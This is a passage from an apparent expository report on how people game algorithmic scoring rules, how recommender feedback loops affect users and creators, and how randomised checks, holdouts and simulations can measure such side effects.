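Unlike the two studies above, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) compared a secret rule with a public one, in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya grant small loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. The researchers could not legally lend money to their subjects, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

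In the first stage, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. Participants received a flat payment in some weeks, and in others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Sending texts was the easiest behaviour to change. Calls were harder, and incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones.

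In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for instance, a high earner. Some participants learned only this, while others also saw the rule. After focus groups struggled with decimals, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026, online appendix) made the rules understandable by rounding the weights, writing each rule as a sentence (so many shillings for every 10 calls, minus so many for every 10 texts) and adding sliders that calculated the payment.

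Participants' behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75% of the estimated effects when they saw the rule, but in only 39% when they did not. This suggests that most people who tried to guess the rule guessed wrong. High earners in the sample made more calls but sent fewer texts, which few people would have expected.

### A rule that anticipates adaptation

The researchers compared two ways of fitting a rule. Both predict a person's characteristic y with a weighted sum, α + βx, where x is a behaviour, such as the number of calls in a week, and β is also the payment for each unit of x. The standard method, a form of regression called LASSO, chooses the weights that best fit past data and drops behaviours that add little. The "strategy-robust" method predicts how people will respond to the weights before choosing them.

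Let x₀ be a person's natural behaviour, and let the cost of departing from it be ½c(x − x₀)². One more unit earns β and costs c(x − x₀), so the person stops where the two are equal:

x = x₀ + β/c

The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With an estimated c of 0.035, the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. The same rule paid 0.625 cents for each call, but with a c of 0.48, the model predicts only 1.3 more calls.

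The strategy-robust method puts this response into the fitting problem. It chooses α and β to minimise the average, over all people i, of

(yᵢ − α − β(x₀ᵢ + β/cᵢ))²

If everybody had the same c, they would all shift by the same amount and the institution could subtract that amount, much as the scholarship committee corrected for coaching with a higher pass mark. Differences in c cause the lasting damage, because the institution cannot tell somebody with a naturally high x from somebody who is good at raising it. In the Kenyan data, people at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

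In an invented case, x₀ is exactly what the institution wants to know, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the people cannot change their behaviour and the other half raise it by 2β, regardless of their x₀. A rule fitted to old data sets β = 1. Half the predictions are then too high by 2, for an average squared error of 2. Subtracting the average shift cuts the error to 1. For other weights, after the same correction, it is

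(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from underweighting a useful feature, and the second is the noise from unequal manipulation. Their sum is smallest at a weight of about 0.59, where the error is 0.29.

The two Kenyan rules for income differed in the same way:

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated c | Standard rule (cents per action) | Strategy-robust rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
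| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | none |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 p.m. | 0.057 | none | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut almost three-quarters of the weight on texts sent. By the model's cost formula, the effort a typical person would waste on adapting falls from about 2.7 cents a week to 0.6. A higher pass mark makes qualified people put more effort into adapting, whereas lower weights on features that are easy to change can reduce both errors and wasted effort.

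Over all the characteristics that the researchers tried to predict, the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them (the root mean squared error) was:

| | Rule kept secret | Rule shown to participants | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Björkegren and colleagues put the cost of transparency at 9.3% for the strategy-robust rule, because they compare its $4.13 with the figure for the secret standard rule that an institution would be replacing. The difference between the two public rules is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the difference for income alone is not.

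Some features of the experiment limit what other institutions can learn from it. Phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the best rule did little better than paying everybody the same. Some of the other characteristics, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, were also measures of phone use. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule once participants saw it, which was much too high. Its prediction of $4.02 for the strategy-robust rule was close to the actual error.

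The usual alternative is to refit the rule whenever people adapt. In the researchers' simulations, refitting performed almost as well as the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. Dropping the features that are easiest to change also did worse, because even a text count contains some information.

### Why the three results differ

| | Colombia | Indonesia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
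| Design | Pattern of scores before and after the release of the algorithm | Questions assigned at random to 34 provinces | Rules and disclosure assigned at random to individuals |
| What people knew | Local officials knew the formula | Households knew the questions | Some participants knew the exact weights |
| Cheapest response | Alter a record | Leave out a television | Send fewer texts |
| Result | Scores bunched below the cut-off | Reports fell 15% for a time; sales did not change | Standard rule's error rose 23% |

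The three results are consistent with people weighing what they would gain against what they would give up. In Indonesia, leaving a television out of an interview was easy, so a vague suspicion that it might matter was reason enough to do it. Few people would actually go without a television for an unknown change in a secret score. In Kenya, the participants who saw the weights could calculate the gain from each text, and they received the money within days. In Colombia, whoever altered a record did not have to make the household any poorer, and a change of a point or two could determine whether a family got health insurance.

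The hard cut-off probably made matters worse in Colombia. Suppose the scholarship's value rose gradually, from nothing at a score of 40 to the full 10 at 60. Each point would be worth only 0.5, so nobody would pay 1 for it. But some unqualified people would receive a partial award, and some qualified people would get less than the full amount.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to test one explanation against another. Only the Kenyan experiment isolated the effect of disclosure, and it involved small sums and harmless behaviour.

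### Secret rules and public rules

Officials often argue, as Denmark's welfare agency did, that people would exploit a rule if they knew it. The Kenyan experiment gives this some support, because participants who saw only the goal did little harm to the standard rule.

But each of those rules had to stay secret for only a week. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and outsiders can work out a rule by watching its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study an African lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy creates inequality between insiders who know how the system works and outsiders who do not. Colombia's situation was similar, because the government gave the algorithm to local officials, some of whom probably had the means and the motive to use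 it.

Secrecy also harms honest people, because someone who does not know the rule cannot spot a mistake in their score or find out how to qualify. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

The Kenyan results suggest that whether an institution must choose between publishing its rule and keeping it accurate depends partly on how it built the rule. A rule that relies on features people can easily change will lose accuracy when it becomes public. An institution can plan for publication by giving those features less weight. The strategy-robust rule did slightly better than the standard one even when both were secret (p = 0.089).

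To do this properly, an institution has to know how hard it is for people to change the behavior it scores, and few institutions know this. Randomly varying the rules to find out is much easier to justify for a phone app than for a family's benefits. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method and asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behavior. According to the model, rules based on the guesses would have performed much better than the standard rule at predicting income, but no better at predicting intelligence.

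Reweighting would not have solved Colombia's problem either, because an official who can enter any answer can change every feature equally easily. Independent checks on a random sample of records would have helped more, whether or not the formula was public.

### When a better application costs almost nothing

The effort it takes to adapt can also change quickly. A language model can draft a tailored cover letter, personal statement or benefit appeal in seconds, which makes it easier to improve anything an institution judges from written text. The Kenyan estimates date from 2019 and 2020 and cover calls and texts, so they don't measure how much easier writing has become, but the scholarship example shows what to expect if adapting becomes easier.

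If each point costs 0.5 instead of 1, applicants can climb 20 points, and a pass mark of 50 lets in 20 unqualified people instead of 10. To restore the right selection, the institution has to raise the mark to 70. The average cost to a qualified person then rises from 1.10 to 2.10 because, although each point costs less, qualified people have to climb further to stay ahead. At 0.1 a point, even somebody with a score of 0 can reach the top of the scale, so no pass mark separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

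An institution in this position has to give the text less weight and look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as verified records, supervised tests or interviews. These checks shift the burden back to applicants. Extra interviews could cause some people to lose benefits they are entitled to, as happened with SNAP's renewal interviews.

Making writing easier can also make selection fairer. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who takes grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness. That may be a reasonable guess about native speakers, but a careful applicant who learned English late will make such errors too. Software that corrects them for everyone removes a misleading signal and narrows the gap between people who could always pay for help with an application and people who could not.

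The distinction between gaming and improvement also applies to appeals. If a claimant has a good case but cannot put it in writing, a language model can draft an appeal that gives the agency facts it would otherwise have missed. If the claimant has no case, the same tool produces a letter that looks just as good. An agency will find it hard to tell the two apart if it judges appeals by the quality of the writing, and much easier if it checks the underlying facts, such as the claimant's actual fortnightly earnings.

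## Feedback between recommender systems, users and creators

Users of recommender systems have more reason to give honest signals than benefit claimants do. Someone who skips a song on a music app usually wants the app to get better at guessing what they like, while a claimant who appeals usually wants the agency to pay, whether or not the claim is valid. But recommender users send signals all day, and the system uses them to decide what to show next, so even small distortions can build up.

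Three feedback loops can run at once on the same platform. In the exposure loop, the system gets reactions only to the items it showed and learns very little about the rest. In the user loop, people's tastes change with what they watch, or people click partly to influence what the system recommends next. In the creator loop, creators produce more of the kinds of videos, songs and posts that the ranking rewards.

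### Two songs that people like equally

Like the patrol loop, the exposure loop is a case of selective observation. Suppose an app has 1,000 recommendation slots a day for two new songs, and 10% of the people who see either song play it. On the first day, the app happens to give song A 600 slots and song B 400, so A gets 60 plays and B gets 40. From then on, the app gives 90% of the slots to whichever song has more total plays, so A gains 90 plays a day and B gains 10. After ten days, A has 870 plays and B has 130.

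Dividing plays by showings would remove this error, since 870 out of 8,700 and 130 out of 1,300 are both 10%, but it would not help a song that the app drops early. If the app shows each new song to ten people and drops any that nobody plays, it will wrongly drop about 35% of songs as good as these two and collect no more data that could reveal the mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some items whose appeal is still uncertain.

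*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes MusicLab, an experiment that tested this loop on real listeners. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but these songs varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its popularity. MusicLab ranked songs by popularity alone, so it is better evidence about charts and "trending" lists than about personalised feeds.

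### Homogenisation and narrowing

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, asked what happens when a system keeps retraining on data shaped by its own recommendations. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item. In one version the recommender trained once, halfway through, and in the other it retrained at every step on all the data so far.

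The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and share 20 of them, the overlap is 20/80, or 25%. The researchers compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When the recommender was trained only once, similar users at first became slightly more alike than they would have under the ideal recommender, but this excess then disappeared. With repeated retraining, the excess kept growing under all four realistic recommendation methods, and users did not enjoy their choices any more as a result. The users who fared worst had generally moved closest to their nearest neighbour's choices.

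The simulation by Chaney and colleagues became a reference point, and *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommender systems, includes a rebuilt version. But the simulated users in the original already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so the recommender influenced them mostly through the order of the list, where the tenth item got about 16% of the weight of the first. Chaney and colleagues also found, in a preliminary test, that weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence could make users both less alike and better off. This suggests that retraining does not have to make users more alike if engineers keep a record of what the system showed them.

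Homogenisation is different from narrowing, although people often complain of both together. If a feed shows one viewer only football and another only cooking, each sees a narrower range, but the two have less in common than before. If everybody watches the same hits, their viewing becomes more alike, even if each person watches a wide variety. Some researchers have found that recommender systems favour blockbusters, and others that they help people discover niche products. Field experiments do not support a general rule, since the outcome seems to depend heavily on the particular algorithm.

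### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 campaign to reduce late-night viewing, which one of China's largest short-video platforms ran as a randomised experiment. The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user has about 400 videos in their feed and spends about 1.8 hours on the app each day.

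Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips in which they told viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform normally gives each candidate video a score based on the user, the video and circumstances such as the time of day, and then shows the videos with the highest scores. From 29 April to 6 May, it added a fixed bonus b to the reminder clips for a randomly chosen 10% of users:

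score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one reminder. It made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee one.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control users. The 18% figure is low partly because about a third of users never opened the app during those hours.

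The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. That week the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall, which for a typical user is a little over two minutes a day. Viewing of live streams, which lay outside the intervention, did not change. The bonus then ended, but the difference in night use lasted for at least eight more weeks. (Weekly totals give slightly lower figures for the campaign week than daily averages do.)

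| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use from 1 to 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| All use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear effect |

After the campaign, the effect on overall use was small and only weakly significant in several weeks, and undetectable in weeks 7 and 8. The effect on night use was clear throughout.

These averages include the large majority of treated users who never received a reminder. For people who got one because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93% in the campaign week. That percentage is misleading because it compares the rise with the average night use of all users, including those who are always asleep by then. People who receive a reminder at 2 a.m. are already using the app, so the rise was almost certainly smaller relative to their own usual night use.

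### Unmet demand or a later bedtime?

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign corrected a mistake in the system's estimates. The system had shown some users too little celebrity-related content, so it had little evidence that they wanted more. The campaign showed them such content, they responded, and the system used those responses to choose their later videos.

Their model also explains why ordinary viewing might never correct the mistake. The system's new estimate of what a user wants is a weighted average:

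new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × new evidence

The weight ω is larger when the evidence is more informative. Changing the feed has drawbacks, so the system does it only when the estimate moves far enough. Suppose a viewer would like 9% of the feed to be celebrity content, the system's estimate is 5%, and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than one percentage point. Ordinary viewing, with ω = 0.1, moves the estimate to 5.4%, which is too little to change the feed. Viewing during the campaign, with ω = 0.5, moves it to 7%, so the feed changes and stays changed after the campaign ends.

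The treated users' feeds did change, and most of the changes lasted:

| Category | Change in its share of recommendations, campaign week | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Sports | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Current affairs and news | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Books | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These are relative changes, so games rose from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most, which fits the authors' explanation. But unmet demand for celebrities does not easily explain why games gained more than twice as much as celebrity entertainment, or why the celebrity gain shrank by more than half as soon as the campaign ended.

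A simpler explanation is that the clips kept some people up late. A viewer who sees a favourite actor at 1 a.m. and stays for another half hour may go to bed later the next night as well. If people watch more games and anime at night than during the day, their feeds will shift towards those categories even if the system learns nothing about celebrities. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but a habit of staying up later could do both. Their category figures cover whole days, which makes it impossible to tell a change in taste from a change in bedtime.

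The authors tested whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If they had, people should have become more likely to play celebrity-related videos in particular when the system recommended them. Instead, people became more likely to play recommended videos of almost every kind, and a category's connection with celebrities made no significant difference. This is good evidence against the advertising explanation. The result is consistent with the learning account if the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, but it is also consistent with people going to bed later, since those who settle in for longer may skip less.

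The authors also expected the biggest change among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, with celebrity content's share rising by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second and third of five groups, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

The reminder may have worked on some people. Among users who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treated group used it about 2% less at night than the control group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

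Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the rise in viewing, but why it did so is much less certain. The platform could have directly tested the explanation that the system's learning caused the rise by leaving the campaign week's data out of training for a random half of the treated users. If those users had gone back to normal while the others kept watching, the system's learning would have been responsible.

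### People who train their feeds

Users may "like" a song partly to influence what the algorithm recommends next, though engineers usually assume that a like only shows what the user thinks of the song. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to find out how often people do this, and analysed data from 657 participants. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants clicked, so any difference in behaviour between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

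The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They also told some that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. Participants who were told that likes and dislikes counted more rated an average of 11.7 songs in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time counted more. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and they skipped through songs faster, apparently to give the algorithm more information.

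People who heard that the like button mattered used it more, but they may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That does not explain well why people who heard only about listening time gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than people who had heard nothing. Expecting recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned.

Many participants said they did this on real platforms too. One avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. Others kept several accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their recommendations, or used private browsing when they just wanted to check something. The researchers put the share who clearly adapt their behaviour at 47%, but this figure is unreliable because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions and its results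 varied widely between them.

This makes ordinary product tests harder to interpret. In the experiment, likes and dislikes differed by 80% between groups who heard songs chosen in the same way. A platform that saw likes rise that much after a change would probably conclude that people preferred the new recommendations. The study did not measure whether the participants who tried hardest got better recommendations, so it does not show that training a feed works.

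### What creators make

Creators often have more at stake than users, because their income can depend on how many people the system shows their work to. Cen and colleagues list several studies in which creators adapt what they make and how often they post. One is "You need at least one picture daily, if not, you're dead" (Arriagada and Ibáñez, 2020).

Researchers have less evidence on how creators respond when a platform changes its ranking. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions*, argue that if a rule penalises one tactic, creators will move to a similar one that is still rewarded. The platform then sees the targeted behaviour decline while the underlying problem continues. This is plausible, but Shu and Wei tested their model by scoring it on 72 public cases with their own rubric, and used no data from inside any platform.

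Changes in ranking can be large enough to give creators a reason to respond. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook's algorithm changes made news less visible. Publishers might have responded by posting less news or making it more sensational, but the fall in visibility does not show whether they did. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the same publishers posted on Facebook and on platforms whose ranking had not changed.

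Generative AI makes it much cheaper for creators to take part in this feedback loop. Suppose a platform pays creators $2 for every 1,000 views. A video that costs $50 to make needs 25,000 views to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the video needs only 500 views, and a creator can post 50 versions for the original $50 to see which one ranks highest.

A larger supply of videos also makes the exposure loop less reliable. Suppose a platform sets aside a million showings a day to try out new videos. If there are 10,000 new videos, each gets 100 showings, but if there are 100,000, each gets only ten. A video that 10% of viewers would like is almost certain to get at least one good reaction from 100 people, but has a 35% chance of getting none from ten. Large numbers of cheaply made videos could therefore keep good new work from being noticed, even if the ranking treated every video alike.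 Researchers need to measure how far AI-made material has changed what appears in real feeds and what human creators choose to make.

### Engagement and what people say they want

A system that ranks by predicted engagement treats a click or a reply as a sign that the person wanted to see the post, but people also reply to posts that annoy them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

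| Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or other out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

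A difference of 0.17 standard deviations is modest, moving a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. The last two rows are the most informative. People were less happy with the political tweets the algorithm chose, even though Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Readers of the algorithm's selection reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

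Ranking posts by what people say they want is an obvious reform, but it could have the side effect of giving them more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by choosing, for each user, the ten tweets out of about twenty that the user had rated most highly. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

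This problem may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, including some polite ones by political opponents.

### Do feeds polarise people?

Lerman argues that social media algorithms drive polarisation by amplifying hostility between groups. The Twitter study supports the claim that engagement ranking amplifies hostile posts, and found that people felt slightly worse about the other side just after reading them. This does not show a lasting change in attitudes, and several large experiments have found no sign of one.

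During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside researchers to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that the algorithmic feed showed people more uncivil content and more content from like-minded sources than the chronological one, but less political content. Although the switch changed what people saw, it had no significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of people on the other political side) over periods of up to three months.

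Nyhan and colleagues tested the "echo chamber" idea more directly by reducing how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, the change did not produce the predicted fall in polarised or extreme attitudes. In a third experiment, reshared posts spread political news but did not detectably affect beliefs or opinions. These results are strong evidence that a few months with a different feed will not make people noticeably less polarised.

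Researchers testing the claim that YouTube leads people to extreme videos have also found little support for it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes an experiment in which each bot first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube had the same information about both. The researchers then compared what the bot watched by following recommendations with what the person went on to choose. On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the people did, and the gap was larger for people who watched a lot of it. Milli and colleagues cite other research showing that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

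The bot study shows that people's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations they would have received. It does not show what those people would have wanted if YouTube had never recommended anything to them. Bots also have no opinions to change, so the study cannot show whether watching a video makes a person want more of the same.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Nature Asia gives the number of participants as 4,965. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider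 important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect, and the researchers offer a convincing reason. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after they switched, so they kept seeing the posts, and the feedback loop continued without the algorithm. Some of the asymmetry could also come from differences between users who started with a chronological feed and those who started with the algorithmic one.

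Even this experiment found no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). A feed can make everybody a little more conservative without driving the two sides apart. The experiment covered only one platform in one year, and another company's algorithm might push opinions the other way or not at all.

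Researchers have also tried to design better rankings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternatives in a large field experiment, four of them intended to reduce polarisation, and reports that platforms can do so without losing engagement. If this holds up over longer periods, it weakens the argument that companies must choose between a calmer feed and a profitable one. It also suggests that earlier studies found no effect partly because the alternatives they tested, such as a chronological feed, removed the algorithm's choices without selecting for anything better.

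### What short trials cannot show

An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. Most participants have also used the platform for years, and its recommendations influenced whom they follow. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that temporarily showing people fewer posts from their own side does not undo those connections. A null result after three months is therefore compatible with a large effect over the previous ten years, but it is not evidence of one.

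Deep attitudes may also change too slowly for such trials to detect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks while political identities take much longer. If the researchers in the sleep-reminder experiment had stopped counting after the first week, they would have seen the rise in viewing but not how long it lasted.

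The timing of a trial can matter as much as its length. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions* used past data to simulate a switch to a chronological feed, month by month. The simulated switch reduced engagement in most months but increased it in about a third, so a company that ran a single one-month test could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The creator loop is the hardest to test because creators respond to the feed that most people have. Suppose 20% of political posts are angry, and engagement ranking raises their share of the feed to 30%. Over several years, creators learn that anger attracts attention and 40% of their posts become angry, which the ranking raises to 50% of the feed. Researchers then give a few thousand people a chronological feed. These people see 40% angry posts instead of 50%, so the researchers measure a difference of 10 percentage points.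 The difference would be 30 points if they could compare the ranked feed with the 20% that people would see if the platform had never ranked by engagement.

A short trial can also overstate the lasting effect on readers, if they get used to angry posts and stop reacting to them. Authors will then eventually have less reason to write such posts.

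## How side effects are measured and limited

A three-month trial cannot reveal a feedback loop that takes three years to develop. Longer or larger trials can, but each design suits a particular side effect, so an agency worried about several side effects needs more than one design.

| What to find out | Design | What researchers randomise | What they compare | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What selective observation hides | Random share of decisions | Which cases officials check, or which items a platform shows | Random cases with cases the score picked | Missed detections or poor recommendations |
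| Spillovers, including displacement | Cluster or saturation trial | Whole towns or districts, and the share of people treated in each | Untreated people in treated towns with people in untouched towns | A large number of towns |
| Slow feedback loops | Long-term holdout | Who stays off the system for years | The two groups, year by year | The holdout group forgoes any benefit |
| Loops in a system not yet in use | Simulation | Only chance events inside the computer | Runs with different settings | Results depend on assumed reactions |

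Strategic adaptation needs random variation in what people know about the rule, as in the Kenyan phone experiment that tested the strategy-robust method.

### What a 5% share of random checks buys

Suppose a welfare office has 30,000 recipients and can carry out 1,000 checks a year. Checks uncover a violation 21% of the time among people picked at random and 32% of the time among people with high scores, roughly as in Rotterdam. If the office chooses everyone by score, it finds 320 violations. If it picks 50 people at random instead, it finds 304 violations in the other 950 checks and ten or eleven in the random ones, a loss of five or six detections, or less than 2% of the total. The real loss should be smaller, because the random checks would replace the 50 lowest-ranked of the 1,000 cases it would otherwise check, which probably contain fewer violations than the rest.

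In return, the office learns how common violations are among all recipients, including those with low scores. After one year, the 95% margin of error on this estimate is 11 percentage points either way, so the office could not be confident that its score beats chance, but after two years it could.

| Share of checks chosen at random | Violations found per year | Violations given up | Margin of error after one year | After five years |
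|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 0 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 5% | 314 | 5 or 6 | ±11 points | ±5 points |
| 10% | 309 | 11 | ±8 points | ±4 points |
| 20% | 298 | 22 | ±6 points | ±3 points |
| All | 210 | 110 | ±3 points | ±1 point |

Comparisons between groups need more data. If two groups each make up half the caseload, five years of random checks cover about 125 people in each, and the margin of error for the gap between them is 10 points. That sample is large enough to expose records that make one group look five times as risky when the true rates are equal, but it could easily miss a true gap of 5 points. Over the same five years, a group that makes up 5% of the caseload would get only 12 or 13 random checks. The office can sample small groups at a higher rate, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

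Investigators should not know which cases were chosen at random, since they may search harder when they expect to find something. Random selection also does not reveal violations that investigators cannot detect. If they never find cash-in-hand work, the estimate will leave it out no matter how many people they check.

The harm a random decision can do varies a good deal between settings. A music app that plays an unpromising song wastes a few seconds of the listener's attention. A lender that approves an applicant it would normally refuse may lose the whole loan, and the borrower may be left with a debt they cannot pay.

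### Trials that can detect spillovers

A cluster trial assigns whole towns, schools or police districts to a treatment, so most spillovers stay within one arm of the trial. A saturation trial, like the French study of job-search help, first randomises the share of people to treat in each town, then which people to treat.

Suppose a job site tests a recommendation tool in 60 towns. It offers the tool to nobody in 20 of them, to half the job seekers in another 20, and to all job seekers in the rest. In the towns without the tool, 50% of job seekers find work. In the half-treated towns, 57% of those with the tool find work, compared with 47% of those without it. An ordinary trial would compare only these two groups and put the gain at ten points. But three of those points come from job seekers without the tool doing worse than they would have if nobody had it. On average, 52% of job seekers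 in the half-treated towns find work, so the true gain is only two points. The fully treated towns would show whether that gain lasts when everybody has the tool.

Such trials need many participants because people in the same town share a local economy and tend to have similar outcomes. With m people per town and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

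1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 people per town and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so the site's 12,000 participants would provide about as much information as 2,400 independent people. Adding towns improves precision much more than adding people to the same towns.

Effects also cross town boundaries because job seekers and burglars travel between towns. Researchers may therefore need to leave a gap between treated and untreated areas or, as in Bogotá, sort untreated streets by their distance from treated ones.

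### Holding a group back for years

In a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group keeps the old system, or goes without one, long after everyone else has the new one. Suppose a new feed raises night viewing by half a percentage point each month, and the platform can detect a difference of 3 points. A three-month trial would miss the effect because the rise would be only 1.5 points, but after two years the holdout would show a gap of 12 points.

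The holdout group keeps the old feed and misses two years of improvements, and some of its members will leave. If only the keenest viewers stay, comparing just the remaining users will make the new feed look less habit-forming than it is. Researchers therefore have to follow everyone they originally assigned, including those who quit.

If the suspected loop runs through the training records, the holdout must also have its own data. The Los Angeles trial lacked this separation. A better test would withhold the forecasts from some districts for several years and fit the software separately to each group's records. For the creator loop, a platform might have to use an entire country or language as the holdout, because creators respond to the feed that most people see. With so few countries or languages to randomise, the estimate would be imprecise.

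### Simulation as a policy tool

An agency can simulate a system before anyone is exposed to it. FairSense, the tool that She and colleagues applied to policing, lending and opioid risk scores, runs such simulations. Its user specifies the design choices under consideration, a definition of unfairness, and a model of how people's circumstances change after each decision. The tool then simulates many possible histories for every combination of settings and ranks the settings by their influence on long-term fairness.

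In one lending example, a bank approves the same share of applicants from two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. If members of that group default more often, their average score falls further. Applicants the bank refuses then apply elsewhere, and the repeated credit checks lower their scores too. A test on the first day would show equal approval rates but not the later divergence in scores.

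Chance makes each simulated history different, so the tool repeats a combination m times until

1.96 × standard deviation ÷ (mean × √m) < 0.05

If the standard deviation is half the mean, this takes 385 runs. The 105 combinations in the policing study would need about 40,000 runs, which is still far cheaper than a field trial.

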